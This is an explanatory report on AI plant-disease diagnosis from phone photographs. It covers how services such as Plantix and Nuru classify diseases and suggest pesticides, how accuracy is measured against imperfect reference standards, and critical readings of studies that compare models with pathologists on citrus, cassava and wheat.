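# AI diagnosis of plant disease from photographs: reliability, expert validation and the risks of treatment advice to farmers

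## How does a photograph become a diagnosis and a treatment recommendation?

AI diagnosis of plant disease uses a computer model to identify what is wrong with a crop from a photograph, which a farmer usually takes with a phone. Most services also recommend a treatment, often a pesticide, a term that covers all crop protection chemicals, including fungicides, insecticides and herbicides.

Demand for diagnosis from photographs comes from a shortage of agricultural advisers. Farmers with a sick crop have traditionally asked an extension officer, who is a public or non-profit adviser. According to GSMA's *Detecting and managing crop pests and diseases with AI*, an article from the mobile operators' trade body, Kenya has one such officer for every 1,093 farms and India one for every 1,162. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) recommends one for every 400. *Plant pest surveillance*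 (Silva, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2021) describes some phone services that send the farmer's photograph over the internet to a human expert. The services in this report use an AI model instead.

The field in its present form began with PlantVillage, a public collection of photographs of single leaves. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained a neural network on these photographs to recognise 38 combinations of crop and condition. It correctly classified 99.35% of held-out photographs from the collection, but only 31.4% of photographs from other sources.

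### The services in use in 2026

Plantix, an app from a German company, is free for farmers, and the company earns money partly by selling product placement beside the diagnosis. The company reports that 200,000 farmers use the app each week and 8 million each year, and that it has been downloaded 40 million times. GSMA gives 135 million downloads, so the counts of active users are probably more reliable. One of the company's pages gives the app's accuracy as more than 90% on field images, and another gives it as about 73–74%.

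Other companies rent Plantix's diagnosis engine. Plantix reports a million diagnosis requests in twelve months from Cropwise, the farm platform of the agrochemical company Syngenta, and 650,000 diagnoses through FarmerChat, a chatbot that the development organisation Digital Green runs on WhatsApp and Telegram. A farmer who checks a Plantix diagnosis by sending the photograph to FarmerChat is therefore using the same engine again.

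PlantVillage's Nuru app dates from 2018 and at first covered only cassava diseases, according to CGIAR's *AI for diagnosing potato diseases will benefit millions of rural farmers*. It later added insect pests such as fall armyworm, a caterpillar that eats maize. Nuru works without an internet connection. A separate app, PlantVillage+, has 400,000 to 500,000 users a month in more than 40 countries, its brand manager told China Daily (2026). That count does not include Nuru users.

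Pl@ntNet, developed by four French research organisations, has a much larger audience, with nearly 25 million users according to INRAE's *Pl@ntNet, a success story* (2026). Most of that use has little to do with disease, because the platform mainly identifies plant species. Its disease service is newer, and CIRAD's *Identifying plant diseases using artificial intelligence* (2026) described it in June as open for public testing.

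Governments also run diagnosis services. India launched its National Pest Surveillance System in 2024. By December 2025 it covered 66 crops and over 432 pest species, and more than 10,000 extension workers used it, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026). In Japan, the public research body NARO supplies diagnostic models that developers can build into their own software. Leimi, a free Japanese app for diseases, pests and weeds in 30 crops, had passed 280,000 downloads by December 2025, according to NARO (2026).

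General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also accept a photograph of a leaf. Their total user numbers don't measure how many people use them for crops.

### From the upload to the name of the crop

Suppose a grower finds small grey spots with dark brown margins on the lower leaves of a tomato plant and photographs one leaf. The cause is Septoria leaf spot, a fungal disease that thrives in warm, wet weather.

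The service first checks the file. Plantix accepts photographs from 200 × 200 to 6000 × 6000 pixels in uploads under 10 megabytes, and JPEG files of about 1600 × 1200 pixels work best. According to its developer guide, *Diseases identification*, Pl@ntNet also rejects a picture if its most probable subject is a person or an object, unless the developer turns that check off. A blurred photograph of a leaf can still pass all of these checks. Pl@ntNet accepts up to five photographs of the same plant, and either the sender or the model labels each one as leaf, flower, fruit or bark.

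A photograph taken from too far away can lose the details needed for a diagnosis. Models usually shrink a photograph before they process it, and the 2016 PlantVillage study used 256 × 256 pixels. If the frame takes in 20 centimetres of plant, each pixel covers about 0.8 millimetres. The University of Connecticut guide *Tomato Septoria Leaf Spot* (2026) gives the size of the smallest spots as a sixteenth of an inch, or 1.6 millimetres, which is two pixels. The black dots in the centre of an older spot, one of the better clues to Septoria, disappear. Many newer models take larger images, but a close photograph still gives them more detail.

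The next step is to identify the crop. According to FAO's *Plantix Crop Doctor*, the Plantix app identifies the plant, then its condition, and then suggests remedies. Knowing the crop shortens the list of possible answers, which in the PlantVillage collection falls from 38 to ten for a tomato leaf. A mistake about the crop affects every later step, but a service can avoid most such mistakes by asking growers, who nearly always know what they planted.

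### Naming the disease

A classifier is a model that assigns an image to one or more categories from a fixed list. Specialists first label a large set of photographs (at Plantix the company's own crop scientists do this), and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. For a new photograph the network produces one raw score, z, for each category. Classifiers that must pick a single answer then usually turn the scores into shares with the softmax formula:

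p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Suppose the list holds only three diseases, and the raw scores for the tomato leaf are 4.0 for Septoria leaf spot, 2.5 for early blight and 1.0 for bacterial spot. The shares are then 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%. They add up to 100% whatever is in the picture, so a leaf with herbicide scorch would also have its shares split among those three diseases. The length of the list therefore matters a good deal. PlantVillage's ten tomato categories are four fungal diseases, one oomycete disease, one bacterial disease, two viruses, a mite and healthy leaves. None is an abiotic disorder, which is plant damage with no living cause, such as nutrient deficiency, drought or chemical injury. Commercial lists are longer. Kindwise's *Protecting the yield with crop.health* reports nearly 288 categories, including nutrient deficiencies.

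An object detector locates symptoms as well as naming them. It returns boxes, each with a position in the photograph, a label and a score, and software discards low-scoring boxes and near-duplicates. On the tomato leaf it might draw eleven boxes marked Septoria and one marked early blight. The grower can then see which spots led to the diagnosis, and a leaf with two diseases can get two names. Counting the boxes also helps where the decision to spray depends on how many insects are present. Training a detector takes extra work because somebody has to draw boxes by hand on the training photographs. NARO's *WAGRI病虫害AI画像診断API* (2026), the manual for the Japanese service, lists a model released in March 2026 that both classifies and detects, alongside a plain classifier from 2022. The service covers twelve crops, including tomato.

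A multimodal model is a general model that takes images and text and answers in free text. It converts the photograph into the same kind of internal units as the words of the question, then generates a reply a piece at a time. Because it has no fixed list of diseases, it can name one that no app developer thought to include, or generate a follow-up question, such as whether the spots began on the lower leaves. It can also name a disease that does not occur in the grower's country. FarmerChat combines the two approaches, using a chatbot for the conversation and Plantix's engine to diagnose the photograph.

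Specialised services usually attach a confidence score. Pl@ntNet returns a ranked list of diseases with scores between 0 and 1; in its guide's example, the first candidate scores 0.914 and the next 0.029. Plantix illustrates its app with a tomato leaf labelled "Early Blight, 96%", while its service for developers grades each diagnosis on five levels from very likely to very unlikely. A chatbot gives no such number unless the user asks, and then it generates the number the same way as the rest of its reply. In all these cases, a score of 96% does not guarantee that 96 out of 100 such diagnoses are right.

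### What a fungicide can reach

The name matters to the grower mainly because it points to a cause, and the cause decides whether a spray can work.

| Cause | Example on tomato | Can a fungicide help? |
|---|---|---|
| Fungus | Septoria leaf spot, early blight | Yes, mostly by protecting leaves that are still healthy |
| Oomycete (looks like a fungus but is closer to algae) | Late blight | Some can; mancozeb and chlorothalonil work, most triazoles do not |
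| Bacterium | Bacterial spot | Mostly no; copper products slow some bacteria |
| Virus | Yellow leaf curl virus | No; growers remove infected plants and control the insects that spread it |
| Insect or mite | Two-spotted spider mite | No, with a few exceptions such as sulphur, which also kills mites |
| Abiotic disorder | Magnesium deficiency, herbicide drift | No |

Some misdiagnoses do much less harm than others. If the system mistakes Septoria leaf spot for early blight, the error will probably do little harm, since both are fungal diseases and chlorothalonil works on both. But if it mistakes bacterial spot for Septoria, the grower pays for a fungicide that has no effect on the bacterium, and the disease keeps spreading.

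### Where the treatment text comes from

Many services use the diagnosis to look up advice that experts have written in advance for each disease. For the tomato leaf, Plantix's *Septoria Leaf Spot* lists copper-based products under organic control and maneb, mancozeb or chlorothalonil under chemical control, at intervals of seven to ten days. It also recommends preventive measures, such as staking the plants and removing infected leaves. The entry gives no dose, and for harvest restrictions it refers the reader to the label, the approved instructions on the pesticide container.

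An agronomist can read and correct such an entry before any farmer sees it, and everyone with the same diagnosis gets the same text. The drawback of this consistency is that the text is just as definite when the diagnosis is wrong. A fixed text also doesn't account for timing. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Tomato Septoria Leaf Spot* recommends copper and chlorothalonil as preventive sprays where the disease keeps coming back, but by the time a grower photographs a spotted leaf, the plant is already infected. Spraying may still protect the upper leaves, but it will not heal the spotted ones.

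Writing the entries takes work, and a system can diagnose problems before it has advice for them. According to Vikaspedia, an Indian government information portal, India's national system identified problems in 61 crops but gave management advice for only 15, including tomato.

Alternatively, a language model can generate the advice. The text can then reflect details the grower has mentioned, such as a harvest nine days away, rain that morning or a local shop that stocks only one product. But it can also contain a dose that no expert wrote down, and nobody can review the text beforehand because the model generates it only when the grower asks. Developers try to reduce this risk by basing the model's answers on trusted documents. South Korea's Rural Development Administration trained its farming chatbot on the agency's own technical portal and books to reduce wrong answers, The Asia Business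 Daily reports.

### Counting the mistakes

Developers summarise how often a system is right with a few standard measures, all calculated from a table called a confusion matrix. The invented example below covers 100 tomato photographs, with the true disease in the rows and the system's answer in the columns.

| True disease | Answer: early blight | Answer: Septoria | Answer: bacterial spot | Total |
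|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early blight | 63 | 5 | 2 | 70 |
| Septoria | 5 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| Bacterial spot | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of all photographs that the system got right: 63 + 15 + 2 out of 100, or 80%.

Precision and recall apply to one disease at a time. Precision is the share of the system's answers for a disease that were correct. It answered "Septoria" 24 times and was right 15 times, so precision for Septoria is 15/24, or 0.63. Recall is the share of true cases that the system found, here 15 out of 20, or 0.75. A system can push either one up at the expense of the other. If it answered "Septoria" every time, its recall would be perfect and its precision 0.20. F1 combines the two and stays low if either is low:

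F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 0.68 for Septoria, 0.89 for early blight and 0.29 for bacterial spot. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these, 0.62, so rare diseases count as much as common ones.

The gap between 80% and 0.62 comes mostly from the bottom row. The system missed eight of the ten bacterial cases and attributed all eight to a fungus, the expensive mistake described in the previous section. These errors barely lower the accuracy because seven in ten photographs in the set show early blight. A system that always answered "early blight" would score 70%.

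All these figures also depend on the row labels, the diagnoses that the testers treat as correct, which researchers call the reference standard. The engineer Raphael Ntonja told China Daily that the PlantVillage+ team does its own labelling of leaf diseases and its own evaluation of the model before release. If the person who labelled the ten bacterial photographs had mistaken Septoria for bacterial spot in four of them, the matrix would count four correct answers as errors.

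## What counts as a correct diagnosis?

Researchers set the reference standard in several ways, and none of them is always right.

| Reference standard | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| PCR, a laboratory test that detects a pathogen's genetic material in plant tissue | The pathogen was in the sample | That the pathogen caused the symptoms, or that the rest of the plant is free of it |
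| Culture, in which a laboratory grows the organism from diseased tissue | A living organism was in the tissue | Anything about viruses and some bacteria, which do not grow in a dish |
| Inoculation, in which researchers infect a plot with a known pathogen | Which pathogen the researchers introduced | That every spot in the plot comes from it |
| Agreement among several experts | The symptoms look typical to trained people | Infections without symptoms, and mistakes that the experts share |
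| One expert | One trained person's reading | How often another expert would disagree |
| Labels from the web | What a website called the picture | Who identified the disease, and how |

### What a laboratory test settles

Huanglongbing, or citrus greening, is an incurable bacterial disease of citrus trees. Researchers usually confirm it with real-time PCR, which copies a stretch of the bacterium's DNA in cycles, roughly doubling the amount each time. The machine records the cycle at which the copied DNA becomes detectable, so a heavily infected sample gives a low number.

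Studies use different PCR cut-offs to decide whether a citrus sample is infected. Braswell, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Root samples provide early and improved detection of Candidatus Liberibacter asiaticus*, followed the US Department of Agriculture and counted anything below 37 cycles as positive. The cut-off is 36 in *Rhizosphere Microbiomes of Citrus Plants in Historically Undisturbed 100-Year-Old Groves*, while in *Core endophyte communities of different citrus varieties from citrus growing regions* anything above 32 counts as healthy. DNA doubles with each cycle, so the five cycles between 32 and 37 represent a 32-fold difference in DNA. A leaf that gives a signal at cycle 34 would be classed as infected under a cut-off of 36 or 37, but healthy under a cut-off of 32.

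A laboratory result also depends on which part of the plant is tested. Braswell and colleagues followed 211 young trees in Florida and Texas, initially without symptoms, and tested their leaves and roots almost every month for most of a year. They eventually found the bacterium in 171 trees. Leaf samples revealed it in only 42% of the infected trees in Florida and 45% in Texas, compared with 99% and 90% for root samples. PCR works better on leaves that already have symptoms, which are the ones farmers photograph, but a negative leaf test still doesn't show that the tree is uninfected. *Immune Tissue Print and Immune Capture-PCR for Diagnosis and Detection* (Ding, Paul and colleagues, 2017) compared PCR with an antibody test on citrus tissue without symptoms. PCR was positive for 64% of the tissue and the antibody test for 83%.

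A positive PCR result proves that the bacterium is in the leaf, but the leaf may be yellow for some other reason. For many fungi, a laboratory can settle the cause by growing the organism, infecting a healthy plant with it and recovering it from the new symptoms, a procedure called Koch's postulates. Braswell and colleagues explain that nobody has completed this procedure for huanglongbing because the bacterium does not grow in culture, but they consider the other evidence that it causes the disease extensive.

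### Labels without a laboratory

Many photograph collections have labels that no laboratory test has confirmed. The labels in *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) come from field plots that researchers had infected with one of three diseases. Where the symptoms in a photograph did not match the plot's disease, experts corrected the label or removed the photograph. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes some photographs in which the disease was hard to see.

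For *AppleScab-LT* (2026), a collection of apple photographs, one annotator outlined the diseased areas and two horticultural experts checked every image. The three discussed any disagreement until they reached consensus. This should catch most slips, but the experts were reviewing an existing label, which is easier to accept than to replace, and the agreed labels don't show how often the three disagreed at first.

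Experts at one Ugandan research institute labelled the 9,436 cassava photographs in the *iCassava 2019 Fine-Grained Visual Categorization Challenge* (2019) by eye. One of the diseases is cassava brown streak, whose viruses often cause few or no symptoms. Some of the leaves labelled "healthy" may therefore come from infected plants, and even careful inspection of the photographs would not reveal the infection.

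The weakest labels come from web searches. For *PlantDoc*, Singh, Jain and colleagues (2019) downloaded about 20,900 pictures by searching Google Images and Ecosia for the names of diseases. Four people sorted the pictures using the text on each website and guidelines from the American Phytopathological Society, and two people checked each image. They kept 2,598. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked extensive expertise in the subject and that some labels may be wrong, for example where tomato bacterial spot is confused with Septoria leaf spot. The same mistake can lead a grower to buy a useless fungicide. PlantDoc is still in use, and *AgroGround* (Alshehhi, Han and Anwer, 2026) tested its models on 986 of the photographs.

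The reference standard also includes the list of permitted answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers construct such standards, describes a mushroom dataset with two labels, edible and poisonous. The edibility of some of the mushrooms was originally unknown, and nobody can now tell which ones.

### Five pathologists and 2,500 citrus leaves

Huanglongbing is hard to tell from zinc deficiency, an abiotic disorder, because both turn citrus leaves yellow between the veins. Growers must remove a tree with huanglongbing quickly to protect the others, while fertiliser often corrects a lack of zinc.

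For *Deep learning–based visual diagnosis of Huanglongbing and zinc deficiency in citrus leaves* (2026), Thepbandit, Martinez Lacasa and colleagues collected 2,500 leaves, mostly mandarin, from commercial orchards in northern Thailand and scanned them on a flatbed scanner. Five pathologists, each with more than ten years' experience of huanglongbing, examined the scans independently, with no information about the orchard. Each classified every leaf as healthy or as having huanglongbing, zinc deficiency or both. The team then compared the votes with PCR results.

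| How the five pathologists voted | Leaves | Share that agreed with PCR |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1,090 | 92.0% |
| 4–1 | 1,214 | 76.1% |
| 3–2 | 80 | 55.0% |
| 3–1–1 | 58 | 48.3% |
| 2–2–1 (no majority) | 58 | 24.1% |
| All leaves | 2,500 | 80.5% |

Agreement among experts is a useful sign of a correct diagnosis but not proof, since PCR contradicted a unanimous panel on 87 leaves. The leaves on which the panel agreed also include all 440 that it called healthy, which were the easy ones. In *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, cassava experts had a similar record against PCR, with 95% for one viral disease and 81% for another.

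The 24.1% figure is odd because PCR tests only whether the bacterium is present, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Either something about these 58 leaves consistently misled the pathologists, or the scoring counted a split vote as a mistake. Suppose two pathologists chose huanglongbing, one chose zinc deficiency and two chose both. No category has a majority, yet four of the five believe that the bacterium is there. Thepbandit and colleagues do not explain how they turned such a vote into a single answer. The figure is best read as a sign that these leaves were hard to diagnose, not as a measure of how often pathologists are right about them.

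PCR also cannot detect a lack of zinc, which is half of the diagnosis. The zinc labels are based on the pathologists' judgement and a chart of deficiency symptoms. The team measured zinc in the leaves to support the labels, but its criteria for assigning a leaf to a category include no zinc threshold.

Huanglongbing and zinc deficiency are also linked. Tian, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Spatial imaging of Zn and other elements in Huanglongbing-affected grapefruit*, infected grapefruit plants by grafting and found significantly less zinc in their leaves a year later. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated physiological and transcriptomic analysis reveals molecular distinctions*, found the same in infected mandarin trees, whose young leaves also looked zinc-deficient. The bacterium may therefore be the only cause of the damage to a leaf in the "both" category, in which case a grower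 who adds zinc to the soil would be treating a symptom.

### Did the team test every leaf?

Thepbandit and colleagues write in their abstract that they tested all samples by PCR. But in one passage of the methods, they write that they tested the leaves that the pathologists had marked as huanglongbing or as both conditions. By their counts, that would be 1,551 leaves, leaving 949 untested.

Most of the paper is consistent with the team having tested every leaf. It reports a PCR result for all 2,500, and a leaf needed a negative test to be classed as healthy or zinc-deficient. If the team tested only the suspected leaves, the pathologists' record would look worse, because any infected leaves they had called healthy or zinc-deficient would have gone undetected. And if the team counted all 949 untested leaves as correct, the 487 disagreements would all be among the 1,551 tested leaves, and the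 pathologists would have been right on 69% of those.

The sample weight raises another doubt. The team reports taking one gram of midrib, the thick central vein, from each leaf, but Cui and colleagues found that whole healthy leaves of a mandarin variety weighed about half a gram. So either the one-gram figure is a misprint or the laboratory pooled several leaves, in which case a PCR result isn't specific to the single leaf in the scan.

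### Did the model beat the experts?

Thepbandit and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,280 of the scans and tested it on 320 others. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.931 and got the complete answer right on 87.6% of the leaves. They compare this with the pathologists' 80.5% and conclude that such models can outperform visual diagnosis.

The two figures aren't comparable because they come from different sets of leaves. Before training, the team removed every leaf on which fewer than four pathologists agreed or the pathologists and PCR disagreed. It then drew 400 leaves per category from the rest. This selection guarantees that the panel's majority answer is correct on those leaves, so the panel would score 100% on the 320 leaves where the model scored 87.6%.

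A single pathologist would score lower than the panel, since one of the five may have dissented. But all five had to agree that a leaf was healthy, and at least four had to agree on any other diagnosis. Even if one pathologist had dissented on every leaf with symptoms, the five would have averaged 85% on the model's leaves. Their true average must be higher, because many of the votes were unanimous. The model is probably about as good as an ordinary member of the panel on leaves that the panel found fairly clear.

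The 87.6% is also likely to be too high, because there was no separate test set. The team used the same 320 scans to choose among eleven network designs and to find the best score cut-off for each condition, which favoured whatever happened to suit those scans. Each scan shows a flattened leaf in even light against a plain background, and Thepbandit and colleagues say they have not validated the model on photographs from orchards.

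The kind of mistake also matters. The model put 20% of the zinc-deficient leaves into the "both" category. Thepbandit and colleagues regard such errors as physiologically plausible because the symptoms overlap. But a grower who believed the diagnosis would think the tree had an incurable infection, and might cut it down when it needed fertiliser.

A fair test would score the model and the pathologists on the same leaves, including the 487 on which the pathologists and PCR disagreed. The team set those leaves aside for separate analysis and reports no model results on them. The model might well beat the pathologists on these leaves, but there is no evidence either way yet.

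### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose a reference standard is correct for 80 of 100 leaves, about the same accuracy as the Thai panel. A perfect model would score 80%, because it would disagree with the 20 wrong labels. A model that reproduced all the experts' labels, including their mistakes, would score 100% but be right on only 80 leaves. Choosing between the two models by score would therefore select the worse one.

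How close a real model comes to the false 100% depends on the kind of error in the labels. Typing errors are random, so a model can't reproduce them on photographs it has never seen. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because a model can learn them. If experts always mistake a certain mottling for zinc deficiency, a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same, and its wrong answers will be scored as correct if the same experts labelled the test photographs.

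When the errors are unrelated and there are only two possible answers, the measured accuracy follows from the model's true accuracy, a, and the accuracy of the reference standard, r:

measured accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

The part after the plus sign covers leaves that the model and the reference standard both get wrong and therefore agree on. A model that is right 90% of the time, tested against a standard that is right 80% of the time, scores 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%.

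Checks of labels have found both effects. In *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling* (2026), a study of white blood cells in human blood, experts re-examined 1,789 images on which a model and the label disagreed. The label was wrong in 54.5% of these apparent model errors and the model in 34.9%, and the rest were ambiguous. The experts also checked 1,954 training images on which the model and the label agreed, and found that in 8.0% the label was wrong and the model had reproduced the mistake.

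Statisticians can sometimes estimate accuracy without a perfect reference. Latent class analysis takes the results of two or more imperfect tests on the same samples and calculates which error rates would best explain the pattern of agreement. *A Loop-Mediated Isothermal Amplification Assay and Sample Preparation Procedure for Sensitive Detection* applies it to two DNA tests for a bacterial disease of strawberries. The method usually assumes that the tests make unrelated errors, which is hard to defend when the tests are a model and the experts who labelled its training data.

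### Agreement beyond chance

Two people can agree often without knowing much. If each of them calls 90% of leaves healthy, at random, they will agree on 82% of the leaves. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

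AgroGround is a benchmark of 1,478 images with labels from eight existing datasets. Alshehhi and colleagues asked a pathologist with more than eight years' experience, who had not helped build the benchmark, to check 300 of the images. The pathologist saw each image with one name and answered whether that disease, pest or other target was visible. Some names were the benchmark's own labels. Others were deliberately wrong, because the benchmark also tests whether models reject wrong names, and some were paired with images of healthy plants. The pathologist did not know which were which.

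Of the 159 images with the benchmark's own name, the pathologist judged the name visible in 130, or 81.8%. In 25 it was not visible, and in four the pathologist could not tell. Leaving out those four gives this table:

| | Pathologist: visible | Pathologist: not visible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: visible | 130 | 25 | 155 |
| Benchmark: not visible | 22 | 119 | 141 |
| Total | 152 | 144 | 296 |

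The two raters agreed on 249 of 296 images, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.841. Chance agreement is (155/296 × 152/296) + (141/296 × 144/296), or 0.501. Kappa is therefore (0.841 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501), about 0.68. For comparison, two pathologists who looked for mouth cancer in the same microscope images reached a kappa of 0.695 in *Mobile microscopy as a screening tool for oral cancer in India*.

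Alshehhi and colleagues also report a much higher kappa, 0.981, between two annotators who judged whether a target was present at all. But both annotators could see the target's name and knew which images were supposed to be healthy. They were confirming labels, so the 0.68 is much better evidence of whether the labels are right.

The check relied on a single pathologist, who can also be wrong, and a disease can be present without being visible in the photograph. Label quality varies between benchmarks. For *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), a set of questions about plant photographs, experts verified 5,000 images. The estimated error rates ranged from 2.1% to 4.4% across crops, diseases and source datasets, and at most 0.5% of labels had an error serious enough to change the recommended treatment.

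Wrong labels had little effect on AgroGround's comparisons between models. When Alshehhi and colleagues rescored their own models on only the images whose labels the pathologist had confirmed, all 30 of the clear differences between them kept the same direction. The absolute scores are less certain. The best model in their tests, Claude Fable 5.2, chose the benchmark's label from four options on 84.8% of the images. If the pathologist is right about the labels, some answers scored as errors may be correct diagnoses, and some scored as correct are probably wrong.

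## Do the systems match pathologists, extension officers and farmers?

The better systems identify diseases from photographs more accurately than farmers and extension officers do, and some come close to pathologists. But the evidence is thin, because few studies give people and a system the same test. The two fullest comparisons, on cassava in 2020 and wheat in 2023, each have a flaw that affects how to read their main figures.

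### Cassava in Tanzania, 2020

In *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, Latifa Mrisho and colleagues compared the Nuru app with researchers, extension officers and farmers. The test covered two viral diseases, cassava mosaic and cassava brown streak, and damage from the cassava green mite. Farmers control the viral diseases by removing infected plants early and choosing healthy stems for the next planting, so they rely on diagnosis to know which plants to pull out.

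The team first checked its experts against PCR. Two cassava experts examined two leaves on each of 75 plants, and a laboratory tested the same leaves for the viruses. The experts' diagnoses matched PCR for 95% of plants for mosaic disease and 81% for brown streak, but these figures include many uninfected plants, which they usually recognised. They detected 19 of the 22 plants infected with mosaic virus and 35 of the 44 infected with brown streak virus. Most of the infections they missed had caused few or no symptoms.

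The main test used 170 photographs from a farm in Tanzania. Ten experts at the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture (IITA) agreed on a diagnosis for each, which became the reference standard. The people tested were 20 researchers, 20 extension officers and 20 farmers, and half of each group had training in cassava pests and diseases. They saw each photograph on a projector for 15 seconds and recorded their answers. To test Nuru, the team pointed phones at the same photographs on a laptop screen.

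| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained researchers | 86% |
| Nuru, June 2020 version | 65% |
| Trained extension officers | 49% |
| Nuru, March 2018 version | 40% |
| Untrained extension officers | 32% |
| Trained farmers | 23% |
| Untrained researchers | 21% |
| Untrained farmers | 12% |

The paper's abstract gives higher figures for extension officers (40–58%) and farmers (18–31%). These don't match the group averages in its results section, but the 2020 app is ahead of both groups on either set of figures.

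The reference standard came from the institute whose experts had labelled Nuru's training images, and all the researchers in the test worked there. The app and the trained researchers could therefore be marked correct for repeating the experts' mistakes, while an extension officer who recognised something the experts had missed would be marked wrong. This matters most for brown streak, which the experts found harder and which appeared alone in 69 of the 170 photographs. But this bias probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 40 points between the app and the trained farmers, and working at the institute clearly didn't help the untrained researchers.

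The farmers' scores are also suspiciously low. Anyone who answered "brown streak" for every photograph would have scored 41%, well above both groups of farmers. Some farmers may not have known the diseases' names, or may have struggled to fill in a coded sheet every 15 seconds. The test shows that the farmers were bad at naming diseases in photographs, but a farmer can notice that a plant is sick and remove it without knowing what the disease is called.

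### One leaf or six?

Mrisho and colleagues also tested the app in the field. Experts picked 15 plants with each of the three problems and five healthy plants, and the team pointed the phone at six leaves on each plant for ten seconds per leaf. Symptoms were intermediate, mild or unclear, meaning that they looked like those of another condition. The table gives the share of leaves on which the app's answer matched the experts' diagnosis of the plant.

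| Condition | Intermediate | Mild | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic disease | 83% | 37% | 57% |
| Brown streak disease | 27% | 13% | 23% |
| Green mite damage | 80% | 23% | 63% |

The app did worst on mild symptoms, probably because most of its training images showed clear symptoms. This weakness matters to farmers because removing infected plants helps most when done early.

The scoring partly explains Nuru's low accuracy on single leaves. Brown streak shows mainly on lower leaves and mite damage on upper ones, so some leaves on a sick plant looked healthy, and the app lost a point for calling them healthy. Experts who judged photographs of the same 300 leaves faced the same difficulty but got 87% right, compared with 53% for the app. For brown streak alone, the experts got 74% right and the app 21%.

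The app was much more accurate when it checked more leaves. With three upper and three lower leaves, it correctly diagnosed 93% of the plants with mosaic disease, 73% of those with brown streak and 93% of those with mite damage. The team made checking six leaves the app's recommended procedure, which is close to how a cassava expert inspects a whole plant.

Checking more leaves also raises the chance of a false alarm. In the field, the app was wrong about 10% of the leaves from healthy plants. If a plant counts as diseased when the app finds symptoms on any one leaf, and mistakes on different leaves are unrelated, checking six leaves would give a false alarm on 47% of healthy plants (1 − 0.9⁶). The real figure may be much lower, because mistakes on the same plant are probably related. The field test included only five healthy plants, too few to measure it.

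### Better phones, but not better officers

The 2018 version of Nuru's scores depended heavily on the phone, with 30% on a Samsung Galaxy 4 and 54% on a Huawei P10. The 2020 version scored between 62% and 68% on five phones. Most of those were newer models, which might have had better cameras. But the Tecno Camon CM was used in both tests, and Nuru's score on it rose from 34% to 68%, so at least on that phone the improvement must have come from the app.

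The team also tested whether using Nuru teaches people to recognise diseases. It gave 30 extension officers and 50 farmers in western Kenya the photograph test before and after a training course. The officers' average rose from 35% to 50%, and the farmers' from 30% to 31%. Half of the participants then spent two weeks using Nuru to inspect 100 cassava plants. The officers' average rose from 49.9% to 50.5%, which wasn't a significant difference. The abstract overstates this result by describing it as a slight increase in skill.

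Naming diseases more accurately may not improve harvests. ATAI's *Improving farmers' access to digital extension for pest and disease management* describes a pilot with farmer groups in Kenya to test whether Nuru raises farmers' knowledge, productivity and income, and lists the results as forthcoming.

### Wheat in the UK and Ireland, 2023

Matching pathologists is harder than matching farmers. Long, Hartley and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of wheat diseases using deep learning networks*, trained a model called CerealConv to classify wheat photographs as healthy or as showing Septoria leaf blotch, yellow rust, brown rust or powdery mildew. They took 19,160 photographs with ordinary phones and a digital camera, mostly in plant breeders' field trials, and kept a fifth for testing. The model classified 97.05% of those correctly.

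To compare the model with people, the team chose 999 of the test photographs. Five pathologists, with between 10 and more than 40 years' experience, classified each one on a screen. They scored 85.9% on average, and the model scored 88.9%. According to the abstract, the model beat the best pathologist by 2%.

The team's choice of photographs determined the model's 88.9% score before any pathologist saw them. The sample contained all 111 test photographs that the model had got wrong and 888 that it had got right. If the team had included only 111 correct ones, the model would have scored 50%.

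The pathologists' score depends on the sample too, because photographs that a model misclassifies are often hard for people. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found that doctors were much less accurate on images of skin lesions that several neural networks had all misclassified, and that they identified none of the basal cell carcinomas, a type of skin cancer, among them. Adding every model error to the wheat sample therefore probably lowered both scores, but nobody can tell how much it lowered each one.

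The published numbers allow a rough estimate of what a random sample would have shown. If the pathologists were wrong on all 111 photographs the model got wrong, they must have been right on 97% of the other 888 to average 85.9%. If they were right on all 111, they were right on only 84% of the others. Across the whole test set, the average pathologist would then have scored between 85% and 94%, still below the model's 97%. This assumes that the 888 were typical of the photographs the model got right, which they probably weren't, since the team deliberately included some on which the model had low confidence. Even so, the sample most likely understated the model's lead on the test set.

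Some of the pathologists' errors were slips. On 160 photographs only one of the five was wrong, and when the group looked at such photographs again, they often agreed on the answer immediately. The published counts imply that a majority vote of the five would have been right on between 85% and 95% of the photographs. A panel might therefore have beaten the model on its own sample.

### What was the model looking at?

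The model and the pathologists made different mistakes. The model recognised 96% of the Septoria photographs, while four of the five pathologists recognised 76–85%, mostly because they mistook Septoria for yellow rust. Each pathologist identified 94–95% of the mildew photographs correctly, better than the model, which was weakest on mildew.

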